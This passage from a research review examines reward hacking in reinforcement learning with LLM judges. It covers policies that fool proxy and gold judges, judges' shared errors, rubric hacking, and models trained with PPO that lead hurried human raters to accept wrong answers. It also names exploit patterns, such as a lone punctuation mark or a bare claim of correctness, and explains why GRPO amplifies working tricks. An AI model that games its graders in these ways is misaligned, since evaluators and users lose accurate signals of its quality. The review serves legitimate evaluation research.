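The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. GPT-4.1 judges Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of Arena-Hard, by comparing each response with a baseline model's. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just above the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. These scores include the benchmark's correction for style, so the correction does little to counter these tricks. The policies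 that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

### Agreement on ordinary responses gave no warning

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each proxy agreed with the gold judge on ordinary responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

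| Proxy judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score after long policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |

The plain 14B judge and the 8B reasoning judge differ by only 1.5 points, yet they led to opposite outcomes. The 4B reasoning judge led to a high gold score even though it agreed with the gold judge less than either 14B judge did.

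Both judges in the "High" rows had trained on the gold judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that detailed supervision makes a better proxy. But I think a proxy that copies how the gold judge reasons may also copy its blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the proxy would also fool the gold judge. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

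### What shared errors do to the measured lead

Write Q for a policy's true quality, on the same scale as P and G. The full amount by which the proxy overrates a policy is

P − Q = (P − G) + (G − Q)

Experiments measure only P − G, the inflation. The other term, G − Q, is the gold judge's own error, which can't be measured without a better evaluator. Any error the two judges share is therefore included in the gold lead and counted as real quality.

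In the earlier invented example, the first online checkpoint led the offline policy by 18 points on the proxy score and by 68% to 60% on the gold score. Suppose a flaw in both judges accounts for 6 of the online policy's 68 points and 1 of the offline policy's 60. The real lead is then 3 points instead of 8, and exploitation accounts for 15 points of the proxy lead instead of 10.

The measured gap is therefore a lower bound on exploitation, as long as the shared errors favor the online policy and the measured inflation is itself exploitation. The first condition usually seems reasonable, because online training optimizes for whatever the proxy rewards. Any exploit that the gold judge detects shows up as inflation, while exploits that fool both judges stay hidden. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, this bound was almost useless because there was little sign of exploitation in the scores,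 even though the responses were nearly all exploitation.

This matters most for experiments that trained the proxy on the gold judge's labels, including those by Tang and colleagues and by Ackermann and colleagues, because the proxy then learns some of the gold judge's errors. These shared errors are a problem if we want to know whether people would be better off with the online policy, but not if "quality" just means the gold score, as it did for Gao and colleagues.

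### Would DPO have avoided the trick?

Liu and colleagues trained no offline policy, so their study doesn't show that DPO would have avoided this failure. There are reasons to expect DPO to be less vulnerable, though. The Llama policy learned its trick over hundreds of rounds of generating responses and receiving scores for them. Offline training provides no such feedback, so the trick would be hard to learn unless some of the stored responses already used it.

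But DPO on gold labels would still learn the gold judge's ordinary biases, such as any preference for length. It can also shift probability toward responses that no label covers. I expect the shared error to be smaller for an offline policy, but not zero.

The missing experiment would keep the same Llama model, gold judge and prompts, and train four policies:

1. Offline DPO on stored pairs that the gold judge labelled.
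2. Offline DPO on the same pairs, labelled by the 8B reasoning judge.
3. Online DPO with that reasoning judge labelling fresh pairs.
4. GRPO with that reasoning judge, to reproduce the original failure.

Repeating the last three with the 14B non-reasoning judge would show whether the type of judge matters. The runs should last at least 1,200 steps, because the trick might not appear by step 600. The final evaluation should be independent of the labelling. It should use people with enough time to check whether each response did what the prompt asked, as well as tasks with checkable answers.

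Comparing the second and third policies would isolate the effect of fresh samples. If the gold judge gave the third policy a larger lead over the second than those people did, the difference would estimate the shared error. A hundred prompts would be enough to detect a policy that refuses everything. Subtler errors would take more prompts. When two win rates are near 50%, a 4-point difference between them reaches two standard errors only with about 1,250 prompts per policy.

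### Adding more judges

A panel of judges should be harder to fool than a single judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel as their gold standard in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions. The training judge checked each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the same criteria.

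When the weak GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the policy increasingly exploited it. Among the medical criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited at each checkpoint, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the proxy and panel scores moved closely together.

When strong judges compared whole responses without a rubric, however, they preferred the model from before training, even though the policy had been trained with the better judge. They did so on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed judges. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Here the error was in the rubric, which the training judge and the panel both used, so a better judge couldn't fix it.

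The judges' mistakes overlapped too. The weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both made the same types of mistake in nearly the same proportions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base model. A stronger gold judge can therefore make fewer mistakes while sharing more of them with a strong proxy. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialized decision models, even with each vendor's higher tier.

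Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the cost of this overlap. Among ten LLM judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, ignoring shared errors made one system look significantly better when an analysis that accounted for them found no significant difference. The usual standard error of a gold win rate accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for errors the judges share.

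### Checking against known answers

On tasks with known answers, researchers can check directly whether a judge has accepted a convincing but wrong answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO on GSM8K. The reward came from LLM judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer, and Wang compared their verdicts with the correct answers.

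| Policy | Judge | Held-out answers the judge accepted | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 points at any checkpoint. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges probably limited that policy's accuracy. The 0.5B policy showed no clear gain even with the true reward.

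Stronger judges were harder to fool, but late in training even the 7B judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. In one case, the only error in the solution was the last sum. A quick reading could easily miss an error like this, whereas the trick in the experiment by Liu and colleagues is obvious to anyone who reads the output. Reading responses is therefore a useful check on a gold judge, but it can't replace checking the judge against known answers.

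### Human raters can be misled too

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether online training can lead models to fool people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote programs.

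For QuALITY, the reward came from either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or one trained on human judgments of similar arguments. For APPS, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

The researchers then asked people to judge outputs for 250 questions per task, without saying which model wrote each output. For QuALITY, 35 raters had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For APPS, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it.

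| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

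Correctness barely improved, so most of the extra approval was mistaken. The trained model's incorrect programs could pass every test a rater wrote, even though the model had never been trained on those tests.

Human raters can miss real gains as well as credit false ones. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On QuALITY, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the models' arguments remained unconvincing. If raters miss real gains, the measured gap would overstate exploitation.

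A later check casts doubt on the QuALITY results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward little except how correct an answer sounded. The policy received only the beginning, which wasn't enough to answer about 86–88% of the questions, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly.

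They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes. PPO then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they cut the passage again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains the lack of learning better than it explains the hacking.

Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study. They report that Wen's group defended the limited information as realistic because human evaluators can't check everything either. The problem was milder in APPS, where the cuts affected about a third of the prompts.

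The human results still show that training against a flawed reward can make wrong answers more convincing to people in a hurry. They are weak evidence that ordinary online training does this. They also don't compare online with offline training, because Wen and colleagues had no DPO policy. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the raters who preferred online DPO's summaries also had an easier job, since a short post is quicker to check than a 5,000-token passage.

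### Which flaws will a policy find?

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a study from November 2026, tried to predict before training which one the policy would exploit first. Their score for each flaw is called its exposure:

exposure = (how often the policy writes the pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

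Each training step used 256 responses. If the policy writes a pattern 4% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the pattern earns about five rewards per step. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only 0.3% of the time earns less than one.

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 patterns that fool some judges, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They used GRPO to train a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on math problems with whole-number answers. The policy almost never wrote these patterns by itself, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data, each at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They did 36 main runs with seven judges and recorded every exposure score beforehand.

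The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of those runs. The first one it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, while the judge's error rate alone picked the right flaw in 6 and the policy's habits alone in 2. The researchers also tested how well each score separated exploited from unexploited patterns in 24 of the runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
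| Judge's error rate on the pattern | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the pattern | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.379 |

A judge's overall accuracy was worse than chance at predicting whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited one judge in all three runs even though that judge had 97.9% accuracy, but it exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that a judge's agreement on ordinary responses is a poor predictor of what happens in training.

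Exposure also correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in nine of ten later runs, with predictions fixed in advance. It was right in three of the four runs in which the researchers blocked one pattern, and in all six in which they had planted only two patterns.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's scaling of rewards offers an explanation. In a group of eight responses, each accepted response gets an advantage of

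√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

where q is the share of responses that the judge accepts. The advantage is about 1.9 when q is 20% and 0.7 when q is 64%. A trick that works therefore gets a much stronger push when most real attempts fail.

The same idea could be used to look for shared errors. To estimate how many rewards go to tricks that neither judge catches, one could multiply a pattern's exposure by the fraction of proxy-accepted cases that the gold judge also accepts. Lyu and colleagues did not need this because a program checked the true answers. For offline training, the closest equivalent would be how often the pattern appears among the preferred responses in the stored pairs.

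The method works only for patterns that someone has already listed, and the study tested it on one small policy with planted flaws. It also predicts only the first flaw the policy exploits, and in several runs the policy later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often. The trick that fooled gpt-oss-120b took hundreds of steps to emerge, so a check of the starting model might well have missed it.
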